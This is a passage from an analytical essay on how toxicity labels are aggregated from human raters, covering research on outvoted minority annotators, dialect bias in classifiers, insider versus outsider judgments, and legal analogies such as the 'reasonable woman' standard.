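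Chen and Lee also simulated what happens when a site acts on such judgments. They drew teams of 20 moderators from Kumar's participants and let one team member decide whether to remove each comment. They then calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. Across four realistic mixes of moderators, one of which matched the US population, perceived toxicity fell by 9% to 11% for LGB users and by 14% to 18% for everyone else. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 11% and 14%. LGB users saw as large a reduction as others only once about 40% of moderators were LGB, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided.

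These gaps are probably overestimated. About three-quarters of the comments with any Black rater had only one. When the simulation picked a Black moderator for such a comment, that same person's rating also represented the view of all Black users, so the moderator's decision was likely to match it. White users had this advantage more often because most moderators were white. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if every group held the same views. In addition, among participants who gave a comment the same toxicity rating, LGB participants had about a third lower odds of wanting it removed than other participants. LGB users would therefore have chosen to leave up some of the comments they found toxic and the simulated moderators left up.

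### Whose judgments does the vote override?

Members of a small group can be outvoted only if they disagree with the other raters. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how often raters disagree with the majority. They used eight tasks from three datasets: one on hate speech, one on whether a text is positive or negative, and six on emotions such as joy and disgust. They compared each rater's answers with the majority labels on the same texts using Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

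Majority labels represented some raters far better than others. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had agreement scores below 0.3 with the majority label, as did about a third of the 1,481 raters who judged whether texts were positive or negative. True agreement was somewhat lower, because each rater's own answer counted towards the majority label.

Only the positive-or-negative dataset had enough information about the raters to compare social groups. The average agreement score with the majority label was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference. Papers on hate speech often cite the racial difference, but it comes from a different task and is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen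 white rater would agree more with the majority label than a randomly chosen Black rater about 55% of the time.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines HateXplain, a hate speech dataset of 20,148 posts in which three raters each labeled every post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Raters disagreed about nearly half of the posts. The dataset doesn't record who the raters were, so the "minority" in the title is one rater out of three, who may belong to any social group.

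What an outvoted rater loses depends on how a site uses the label. Suppose every rater labels a post either "hate speech" or "offensive". A site that removes both kinds of post acts on every rater's objection, whichever label wins. But a site that bans people for hate speech and only hides offensive posts follows the majority's view of how serious the post is and ignores the outvoted rater's.

Raters disagreed on 68% of the posts with the majority label "offensive", compared with 51% of the hateful posts and 36% of the normal ones. The paper interprets this pattern as a result of raters having different thresholds for hate. That may be right, but "offensive" is also the middle label, so raters can depart from it in either direction. Posts with this label would therefore draw more disagreement even if all raters had the same thresholds but sometimes applied them inconsistently.

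The classifier trained on majority labels reproduced them for about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since three other raters might well have produced a different majority. More worryingly, the classifier's average confidence was still 71% when it mislabeled posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. A moderator who saw that score would not know that the raters had split.

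Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to recover the reasons behind outvoted judgments of the chatbot conversations in DICES. A language model marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. A simple program then searched for combinations of concepts that predicted when a group's majority would call a conversation unsafe. The researchers compared the resulting rules for each group with the rules learned from the majority vote of all annotators.

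One rule held for Millennials but not for older raters. Millennials considered a conversation unsafe when the user made false claims and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In one example, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest.

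For most groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. The rules explained fewer of these disagreements for white raters, women, Generation Z and people with a college degree. Those were the largest groups in their categories, so the majority vote already reflected much of their opinion. Women were therefore not the ones most likely to be outvoted on this panel, even though they may have less power than men in many settings.

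The method treats every conversation as safe until some rule marks it as unsafe. It can therefore detect harm that the majority missed, but not conversations that the majority flagged and a smaller group considered fine.

### Are outvoted labels mistakes?

Aggregation can discard minority labels that are justifiable, as well as mistakes. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, checked 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets about sexism. An expert classed an outvoted label as valid if someone could explain and justify it, and as noise if it seemed arbitrary. The expert judged the disagreement valid for 69% of the posts in one dataset and 76% in the other.

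Two of the three raters saw no sexism in a post saying that an "evil woman" deserved execution by hydrogen bomb. The third labelled it incitement to harm, and the expert accepted that label as valid. Another post said that only men should go to war or join the police. One rater labelled it a backhanded compliment, but the expert classed that label as noise because the post doesn't compliment anybody.

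This is a lenient test, since a resourceful reader can justify most labels after the fact. GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert 87% of the time, but the prompt asked whether the outvoted label was valid and, if so, why, which encourages a yes. Many of the valid labels also didn't express opposition to the majority's view. In the dataset with the 76% figure, raters had to pick one of eleven types of sexism, and often several fitted. A rater who chose "dehumanisation" for a post that the others labelled as an insult may have disagreed with them only about which label to choose.

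The choice of a single type still affects what a classifier can learn. Pandya and colleagues relabelled the posts with the least popular answer instead of the most popular. Five subtler or more harmful types, including condescension, threats and backhanded compliments, then made up 26% of the labels, compared with 11% under majority vote. They made up 12% of the labels chosen by an expert whom the dataset's makers hired to settle disputes. If we trust the expert, majority vote discarded many defensible readings but usually kept the best one.

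In the other dataset, five raters classified each post's content and phrasing, and the researchers converted each rater's choices into a verdict of "sexist" or "not sexist". The verdicts split on about a third of the posts. Taking the less popular verdict on those posts raised the share labelled sexist only from 31% to 34%. This implies that the outvoted verdict was "sexist" on roughly 18% of all posts and "not sexist" on roughly 16%, so the outvoted raters were nearly as likely to have seen no harm as to have seen it.

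Training on the less popular answers had a much larger effect. One classifier labeled 49% of posts sexist after training on these answers and 28% after training on majority labels, even though the two sets of labels differed by only three percentage points. When trained on the less popular answers, it was also much less accurate at reproducing its training labels, which suggests that those labels contained more noise or reflected subtler distinctions.

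HateXplain offers a different check, because its raters highlighted the words that justified their label. Among pairs of raters who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had evidently read the post, but they could still have chosen hastily between two similar labels, which highlighting wouldn't reveal.

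Some outvoted labels are errors. Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot's reply. Overriding a label based on a misread instruction doesn't discard anyone's viewpoint. Anyone who wants to keep minority judgments therefore has to find out why raters disagreed.

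### Harmless speech that classifiers flag

It is harder to trace why a classifier flags a harmless post than why a rater's label was outvoted. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of the error: who is online, the raters' prejudices, and how researchers choose which texts to label.

Jigsaw's remedy for the high score of "I am a gay man" also tested the last of these. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier could do quite well by treating the word as a sign of toxicity.

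"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" added 4,620 harmless passages with identity words to the original 127,820 comments and left every existing label unchanged. On artificial sentences such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything" and "I hate all Muslims", the chance that the classifier ranked a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages lowered it to 94.6%, so the gain came from the identity words and not from the extra data. The improvement is modest, but it came without any change in how votes were counted. At least part of the classifier's bias against identity words therefore came from the choice of texts and from a model that overgeneralised.

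Dialect is a harder case because the raters themselves went wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, but gave "I saw him yesterday", which means the same thing, 6%.

Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. One classifier wrongly labeled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. On another set of tweets, from users who had stated their race, it was about 1.5 times as likely to label a Black user's tweet offensive as a white user's. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*,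 found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

The choice of texts may again explain part of this. One of the two collections consists of tweets found by searching for words from a database of hate speech terms, and 77% of the tweets received the label "offensive". Such a search finds friendly uses of these words as well as insults.

To see how raters affected the labels, Sap and colleagues asked three groups of crowd workers about the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's probable dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the text said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33% among workers shown the dialect and 30% among those told to consider race. The workers may partly have wanted to avoid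 seeming prejudiced, and a note about dialect doesn't teach anyone what a phrase means. Still, changing only what the workers knew shifted their judgments.

This problem arises before the labels are aggregated. If four out of five raters misread a greeting, a majority vote passes on their mistake, averaging doesn't remove it, and a dataset that keeps all five answers records it four times. Preventing the mistake requires giving raters the information the task left out or recruiting raters who know the dialect.

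Biased labels can also affect programs that write text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, less toxic. One was to train it further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words, and the fourth was to generate ten continuations and keep the least toxic. All four relied on the labels in Civil Comments.

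The researchers then measured the models' perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. One steering method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. With the other method, the gap between dialects widened as the researchers increased the steering strength. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was close to 400 times as high. Crowd workers who compared continuations also judged the detoxified models worse at continuing tweets in African American English, especially at staying on topic.

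Xu and colleagues attribute the bias both to raters who don't know the dialect and to a sample in which many toxic comments attack minorities. To avoid unclear cases, they had dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of its raters called toxic. The bias remained, so it can't come entirely from contested comments on which the raters who saw toxicity were outvoted. Dropping those comments may have made the bias worse. Under majority vote, most of them would have counted as harmless, and some probably contained an identity word or a friendly slur that a few raters had flagged. A model needs such comments to learn that those words can be innocent.

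Drag queens, who often trade insults affectionately, face the same risk. *Fighting hate speech, silencing drag queens?* by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes examines this risk, and Xu and colleagues cite it among their evidence that toxicity classifiers mistake such language for abuse. Raters who see only the text don't know that the speakers are friends, so missing context is at least as likely a cause of these mistakes as vote counting.

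Newer research suggests that the problem also affects newer classifiers and human users. Chen and Lee note that *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (2024) found that both algorithms and ordinary users disproportionately flag posts in which people describe racism they have experienced. Seeing these posts flagged reduced Black users' sense of belonging. If users make the same mistake as the classifier, a better training method won't be enough, because the classifier will keep learning the mistake from the labels.

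### Outsiders see too much harm and too little

Many proposals for protecting minorities assume that outsiders overlook harm, so fairer labels would be stricter. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ModelCitizens* by comparing ratings from insiders, who belong to the group a post is about, with ratings from outsiders, who don't. The study covered eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Six raters in the United States, three of them insiders, judged each of 6,822 posts. All six rated how toxic the post would be to the group it was about, on a scale from 1 to 5.

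Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Any two small panels disagree fairly often by chance, but chance disagreement should be about equally common in both directions, and for several groups it wasn't:

| Posts about | How outsiders' ratings compared with insiders' |
|---|---|
| Asian people | less toxic: outsiders more often missed harm |
| Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women | more toxic: outsiders more often saw harm that insiders did not |
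| Latino, Mexican and Muslim people | more evenly balanced |

Outsiders also more often overstated the harm in posts about Jewish people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to prejudice against some of these groups and overcorrect. This is plausible, though the study didn't test it. With posts about Asian people, outsiders may instead have treated a stereotype as harmless because it sounded positive. Munir and colleagues report that models also underestimate the harm in subtle slights against disabled people. A hearing rater who sees nothing wrong with telling a deaf person "You speak so well!" would teach a classifier to make that mistake.

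Adding context didn't reliably reduce disagreement between insiders and outsiders. When the researchers added invented comments before and after a post, insiders and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on all the other groups. On average, outsiders missed more harm with the extra comments than without them.

The researchers also tested existing tools, treating the insiders' judgments as correct. Perspective labeled 59% of the test posts correctly. Calling every post harmless would have scored about as well, since only about 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool both did worst on posts about Black people (51% and 54%). These percentages don't distinguish missed harm from over-flagging. Language models wrote all the posts, so the tools may do better or worse on posts written by people.

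The choice of raters mattered more than whether their labels were merged. A classifier trained on insiders' labels agreed with insiders on 75.2% of the 669 test posts, and one trained on the majority vote of all six raters agreed on 74.9%, a difference of about two posts. A classifier trained only on outsiders' labels agreed with insiders on 72.3%. Majority vote therefore reduced agreement with insiders only slightly when they made up half of the panel, which they almost never do in an ordinary pool of raters.

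Because outsiders err in both directions, adding more sensitive raters can't repair a label by itself. Take two posts. One is a coded insult, which 80% of insiders and 20% of outsiders would flag. The other is a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur, which 20% of insiders and 60% of outsiders would flag. Five raters judge each post:

| Panel and rule | Chance of flagging the coded insult | Chance of flagging the friendly greeting |
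|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, insiders 10% of the pool | 11% | 61% |
| Same, but two of the five raters flag everything | 59% | 91% |
| "Any flag" rule, insiders 10% of the pool | 78% | 98% |
| Majority vote, insiders 50% of the pool | 50% | 32% |

The two raters who flag everything catch many more coded insults, but they also make the greeting's label wrong nine times out of ten. The "any flag" rule has the same problem. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group objects, which could over-flag for the same reason. Only raising the share of insiders improves both labels, because the example assumes that insiders usually judge both posts correctly. But members of a group often disagree among themselves, notably about reclaimed slurs.

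## Should the people a comment targets decide whether it is harmful?

If insiders judge comments about their group better than outsiders do, a site could simply let the insiders decide. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw, proposes something close to this, with the people whom toxic comments are likely to target being the ones to "determine the ground truth". The argument runs roughly as follows:

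1. The people a comment targets bear most of the harm it does.
2. Their experience has taught them things about such comments that other people don't know.
3. Other people give their word less credit than it deserves.
4. So their judgment should count for more than other people's.

This is a good argument for giving targets more weight than a majority vote gives them, but a much weaker one for letting them make the final decision.

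### Who bears the harm

In September 2022, after Queen Elizabeth II died, the Australian senator Mehreen Faruqi tweeted that she could not mourn the leader of a "racist empire". Another senator, Pauline Hanson, replied that Faruqi, an immigrant, should pack her bags and "piss off back to Pakistan". Faruqi sued and, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hanson v Faruqi* (2026), testified that Hanson's tweet had a silencing effect on her and that she now moderated herself when speaking about colonialism or racism. Her testimony is fairly direct evidence that the tweet was toxic under Jigsaw's definition, because people usually know before anyone else does that a comment has driven them out of a discussion.

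People who bear the harm of a comment have a strong claim to be heard, but not obviously to decide. A burglary victim, for example, testifies at the trial but doesn't sit on the jury. Removing a comment also disadvantages its writer, who may belong to the group the site is trying to protect if the comment is a friendly use of a reclaimed slur.

The other raters may not be neutral either, since some of them might write comments like the one they are judging. This is a reason to consider both groups' judgments rather than let one group decide.

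The first premise settles the question when a decision affects only the target. If Faruqi wants to hide every tweet that tells her to leave the country, nobody else loses much, so there is no reason to ask a panel whether she is right to mind.

### What experience teaches

The best-known defence of the second premise is standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It holds that people with less power can often see parts of social life that more powerful people overlook. In "Learning from the Outsider Within" (1986), the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white homes, where they saw their employers up close but did not share their employers' view of themselves. Power also affects what people need to learn. A servant may lose her job if she misreads her employer, who risks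 much less by misreading her. Similarly, a Jewish reader has more reason than most people to find out what brackets around a surname mean.

Nancy Hartsock, a founder of standpoint theory, held that people achieve a standpoint by working to understand their situation, rather than getting one automatically from being in it. Most standpoint theorists don't claim that belonging to a group makes someone an expert on it. A platform that selects raters by ethnicity finds people who have had more opportunity to develop a standpoint, but some of them won't have developed one.

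*Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation*, by Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues (2022), gives several examples of what targets know. Their project, AI4Dignity, asked fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to collect and label hateful posts. A Brazilian fact-checker picked out a hoax claiming that President Biden had appointed an LGBTQI+ person to run the education department. The post contained no insult, but the fact-checker recognised the suggestion that such a person would endanger children, and thought that only someone in a target's position could notice it.

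In India, the fact-checkers discussed posts with the Hindi phrase "ke naam par", meaning "in the name of". One of them took it for mild nationalist rhetoric. Another explained that people use it to mock Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste system, for getting jobs and university places through quotas. People close to the problem knew this first, but they could teach it to others, and after that explanation anyone in the meeting could have labeled the next such post correctly.

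A Kenyan example is harder to reconcile with the idea that targets should decide. Some Luo people call the Kikuyu "Jorabuon", from a word for potatoes, and a fact-checker explained that they do so when they don't want the Kikuyu to realise who they are talking about. A Kikuyu rater might well see nothing wrong with a post containing the word, so the best judge of it is someone who speaks Luo.

Experiments also suggest that knowledge and group membership are different qualifications. In "Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?" (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers' labels for tweets with those of feminist and antiracist activists. The crowd workers labeled tweets as racist or sexist more often than the activists did. Goyal and colleagues describe the crowd workers' extra labels as mistakes, which assumes that the activists were right. The activists qualified through their knowledge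 of the subject, not because each tweet was about them, so the study is better evidence for asking informed people than for asking targets. Informed people make mistakes too, and Goyal and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber that a classifier trained on experts' labels marked tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English.

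### Three pools of raters

Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of group membership more directly. They took 25,500 news-site comments from Civil Comments, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. A contractor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment. To qualify, raters had to do well on 50 screening questions. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening so that raters wouldn't learn a "correct" answer to the cases under study.

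On average, the pools barely differed. The table shows each pool's odds of giving a harsher rating, relative to the control pool's odds:

| Question | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is it toxic? | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Does it attack someone's identity? | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Is it an insult? | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Is it profane? | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Is it a threat? | 1.22 | 1.40 |

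Larger differences on individual comments mostly cancel out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one step on a four-step scale. The LGBTQ pool's average differed from the control pool's about as often. Some of these differences are due to chance. If a comment splits raters evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", two panels of five from the same pool will differ by at least that much about 11% of the time.

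The most extreme cases are harder to attribute to luck. One commenter wrote, apparently mocking a double standard, "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control raters called this toxic and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter said it was surely an oversight that a news story hadn't mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters called this toxic and none of the control raters did. The control raters seem to have reacted to the mention of skin colour in the first comment and missed the insinuation in the second. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so they show what insiders can notice but not how often they notice it. ModelCitizens also found that outsiders both flag harmless content and miss harmful content.

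The researchers then trained a classifier on each pool's ratings and tested all three on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters ranked a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the control classifier and 71% for the one trained on African American raters. The classifier trained on African American raters did better than the control on harmless sentences containing "Muslim", but worse on those containing "gay" or "queer". Three classifiers are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that experience of one kind of prejudice doesn't make someone an expert on another. HateCheck also can't fully measure what insiders know, because the people who decided its correct answers were not specially recruited from the groups concerned.

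### Whose word gets discounted

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a listener's prejudice makes them believe a speaker less than they should. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. A moderator who dismisses a Black user's complaint because he thinks Black people are oversensitive commits the same kind of injustice.

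Majority vote doesn't fit this description very well. The program that counts the labels has no information about who gave them, so it would discard a lone flag whether the rater was white or Black. If the flag was right, the resulting label is wrong, but not because anyone thought less of the rater.

Fricker's second concept, "hermeneutical injustice", fits better. It occurs when a group's lack of power has left a gap in shared ideas, so that its members struggle to make sense of an experience or explain it. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no name for her reason for leaving and put it down as personal. The term "sexual harassment" came into use only after women at Cornell met, compared experiences and looked for a name. A deaf rater who flags "You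 speak so well!" may be in a similar position on a panel of hearing people who have never thought of such a compliment as a slight.

The third premise also supports less than it seems to. Correcting testimonial injustice means believing people as much as the evidence warrants, which would give an unfairly doubted person the same credibility as everyone else. Any extra weight for that person's judgment has to be justified by the second premise, which is about what they know.

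### The reasonable woman

Once sexual harassment had a name, courts had to decide whose reaction to it counted. Judges traditionally ask how a "reasonable person" would react, so that the ruling doesn't depend on the views of the accused or of an unusually sensitive complainant. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a US appeals court instead asked how a "reasonable woman" would react.

Kerry Ellison worked for the federal tax service in California. A colleague she hardly knew gave her a note saying that he had cried over her, and later sent her a long letter that described watching her. A trial judge dismissed her harassment claim because he considered the behaviour trivial. The appeals court accepted that the colleague might have seen himself as a modern Cyrano de Bergerac wooing her with words. But women are far more often the victims of rape and sexual assault, so a woman could reasonably see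 a threat in what a man saw as only an embarrassing love letter. The court concluded that "a sex-blind reasonable person standard tends to be male-biased", and told judges and juries to take the point of view of a "reasonable woman" (Los Angeles Times, *Ruling May Curb Harassment*, 1991). It kept the word "reasonable" so that employers wouldn't have to satisfy an exceptionally sensitive employee.

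This is a legal version of the second premise. The court explained why women's experience would make their judgment better informed, but it still didn't let the individual woman decide her own case.

Critics objected to the compromise on several grounds. In *The Reasonable Woman in Sexual Harassment Law and the Case for Subjectivity*, Blackwood argued that the new test still upheld the status quo. An essay called *The Reasonable Woman* recalls the complaint that the experiences of relatively privileged white middle-class women had eclipsed those of other women, which raises the question of which woman a judge would imagine. The New Republic's *Reasonable Women* quoted Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, as saying that generalisations about women or men couldn't reliably guide her decisions about individuals. Relying on them would be the ecological fallacy again. The article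 suggested considering the harassment from the actual victim's perspective instead.

The Supreme Court took up part of that suggestion in *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993). A victim must have found the workplace abusive, and a reasonable person must also find it so.

### The reasonable member of the group

Australian law is closer to the problem of labeling comments. Section 18C of the *Racial Discrimination Act 1975* makes it unlawful to do something in public because of a person's or group's race, colour or national or ethnic origin if it is "reasonably likely" to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate them. In Faruqi's case, the judges asked how a reasonable person in her position and a reasonable member of the groups concerned would react to Hanson's tweet. They defined those groups as people of colour who are migrants or have recent migrant heritage, and Muslims who are people of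 colour. Hanson wanted to limit the group to Twitter users, but the court refused. She lost at trial in 2024 and again on appeal in July 2026.

The test deliberately leaves out the average Australian. In *Eatock v Bolt* (2011), the judge warned that applying general community standards could reinforce the prejudice the law was meant to counter. Feinberg's person chosen at random would have raised the same problem.

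An objection from a member of the group doesn't settle the matter either. A sports stand in Toowoomba was named after a white rugby player of the 1920s, and the name included his nickname, a slur for Black people. Stephen Hagan, an Aboriginal man, sued to have the word removed. The trustees had consulted other local Aboriginal people, who had not objected to keeping it, and in 2000 the Federal Court ruled against him. Three years later, a United Nations committee on racial discrimination sided with Hagan. It reasoned that people could now consider the word offensive even if they hadn't for a long time. If three raters in ten flag a comment because a norm is starting to change, a label that is correct for today's group could soon look wrong.

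Besides considering how a reasonable member would react, the judges must also decide whether the speaker acted because of race and whether an exemption applies. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *At a glance* lists artistic works, scientific debate and fair comment on matters of public interest among the exemptions. Hanson's claim of fair comment failed because the court found that she hadn't acted reasonably and in good faith. A website could similarly ask targets what a comment means and how it affects them, then use its own rules to decide whether satire or news reporting should stay up.

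The comparison has limits. In Faruqi's case, the trial judge heard four days of argument and evidence, including testimony from Faruqi, experts and nine other people speaking about their own lives. A rater spends a few seconds on a single comment. A judge can also reject a reaction as unreasonable, while a poll of insiders counts every reaction.

### When insiders disagree

Asking a group for its view works best if its members roughly agree, and they may not agree about reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Members of the affected communities then answered seven questions about each post, such as whether it used the word in a derogatory way and whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech.

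Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These figures match the average across the seven questions, some of which were hard, such as classifying the type of reclamation. Results for the question that matters most to a moderator were a little different:

| Should the post be reported as hate speech? | n-word | f-word | b-word |
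|---|---|---|---|
| If the writer belongs to the group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| If the writer doesn't belong to the group | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The study had only 21 raters: six for the n-word, six for the f-word and nine for the b-word. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, three networks for people who work on AI, because they wanted raters who already understood content moderation. They don't claim that the results generalise. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. Six AI researchers from one network could be more alike than six random members of a community, but these networks are international, and several raters had grown up with other slurs in other languages.

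The figure of −0.06 could come from near-unanimity, even though it looks like the worst disagreement of all. If each rater says "report it" for a random 95% of posts, two raters agree about 90% of the time, but alpha is still zero because it discounts agreement expected by chance. Both people the researchers interviewed about the n-word thought only Black people should use it, so the raters may have reported almost everything by outsiders. I would not read the figure as evidence that Black people are divided about white people using the word.

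The other figures are still low, partly because raters saw only the text. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and another found it meaningless. Some posts with the f-slur turned out to be using British slang for cigarettes. More context would probably have settled cases like these.

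Letting the targeted group decide wouldn't have settled every case. One trans interviewee didn't use the f-slur because they thought cisgender gay men had reclaimed it and considered themselves an outsider to the word. A platform's "LGBTQ" annotator pool would have counted this person as an insider. Chance and colleagues conclude that shared identity is not enough to produce reliable labels for reclaimed slurs, and their evidence, though thin, supports that.

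A group's combined answers can still reveal a large, consistent error in automated scores even when its members disagree about single posts. Chance and colleagues asked six raters, who often disagreed, whether they would report posts with the n-word, then compared the share who would report each post with Perspective's score for identity attacks. The average gap was 0.14 when the raters imagined a writer who wasn't Black and 0.42 when they imagined a Black writer, so Perspective's scores were much closer to the raters' view of outsiders using the word.

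### Outnumbered or marginalised?

Anyone who wants to give minorities more weight also has to say who is a minority. During the AI4Dignity project, an Indian fact-checker asked whether online attacks on the right-wing group in Kerala counted as speech against a minority. The group is a numerical minority in that southern Indian state, and members of the communist party often attack it online. Udupa and colleagues answered immediately that a right-wing community doesn't deserve protection simply for being a minority in one region, and that the fact-checkers should consider the dehumanising language it spreads.

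They were right that small numbers in one state don't make a group marginalised, particularly if it is powerful in the country as a whole. But they based their judgment on what the group says rather than how much power it has, and a site that did the same could withdraw protection from any group whose opinions it condemned. In Kerala's Kannur district, communist and Hindu nationalist party workers have been killing each other for decades, so a threat against a right-winger there may be serious. A moderator could put such a threat in AI4Dignity's separate category for speech that creates an imminent danger of violence, without deciding whether the target belongs to a marginalised group.

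In Kenya too, group size was a misleading guide to who was targeted. The project's list of target groups included "ethnic minorities", but the Kenyan fact-checkers pointed out that much of the hateful speech there concerned the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, both large groups. The team added "large ethnic groups" to the list and had more than half of the Kenyan passages labeled again. Brazilian fact-checkers asked to add "women", and German ones wanted to separate refugees from immigrants. Udupa and colleagues call the list an active political choice, which seems right, and someone has to make that choice before anyone can count a rater as an insider.

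### When the outvoted rater is a bigot

Some people are outvoted because of their prejudices. In one of two experiments in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, such as one asking why there was no white history month. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these five posts (correlation −0.57).

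Part of this correlation follows almost directly from what the scale measures. The scale covers, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it is unlikely to see much wrong with asking for a white history month. The same link is a problem for any rule that gives extra weight to every outvoted rater. If four raters flag the post and a fifth doesn't, the rule would boost the fifth rater's judgment, which may well come from prejudice.

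The raters' own race mattered much less than their beliefs. Black participants gave the five posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants 3.59. Race accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 26% for racist beliefs. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found five other posts, written in African American English, although one might expect people who know the dialect to judge it more kindly. But the researchers had excluded posts with swear words or slurs from that set, which left little for people unfamiliar with the dialect to misunderstand.

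A site could screen out raters with racist beliefs. This would probably improve its labels for anti-Black posts, but it would also mean choosing raters by their political opinions, since conservatism, support for free speech and racist beliefs all predicted lower ratings. Someone who defends a right to offend may still recognise the offence. A less intrusive approach is to ask dissenting raters for their reasons. The rest of the panel can check a reason like "This phrase is a code for Jews", but not one like "people are too sensitive". However, people can recognise a wrong before they have the words to explain it, as Carmita Wood's case shows, so a rater who can't give a reason may still deserve a second look from somebody with similar experience.

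### More weight, but no veto

In the best version of the argument, targets' judgments count as evidence. They get extra weight on the kinds of comments that targets judge more accurately, and no single rater's flag decides the label.

Suppose that one comment in ten about some group is harmful. Insiders flag 80% of the harmful comments and outsiders only 20%, while both flag 10% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, an insider's flag multiplies the odds of harm by eight and an outsider's flag by two. An insider's decision *not* to flag a comment is also informative, and cuts the odds to less than a quarter. If ten raters judge independently and two of them are insiders, two flags can mean very different things:

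| Who flagged the comment | Probability that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| Both insiders | 73% |
| One insider and one outsider | 15% |
| Two outsiders | 1% |

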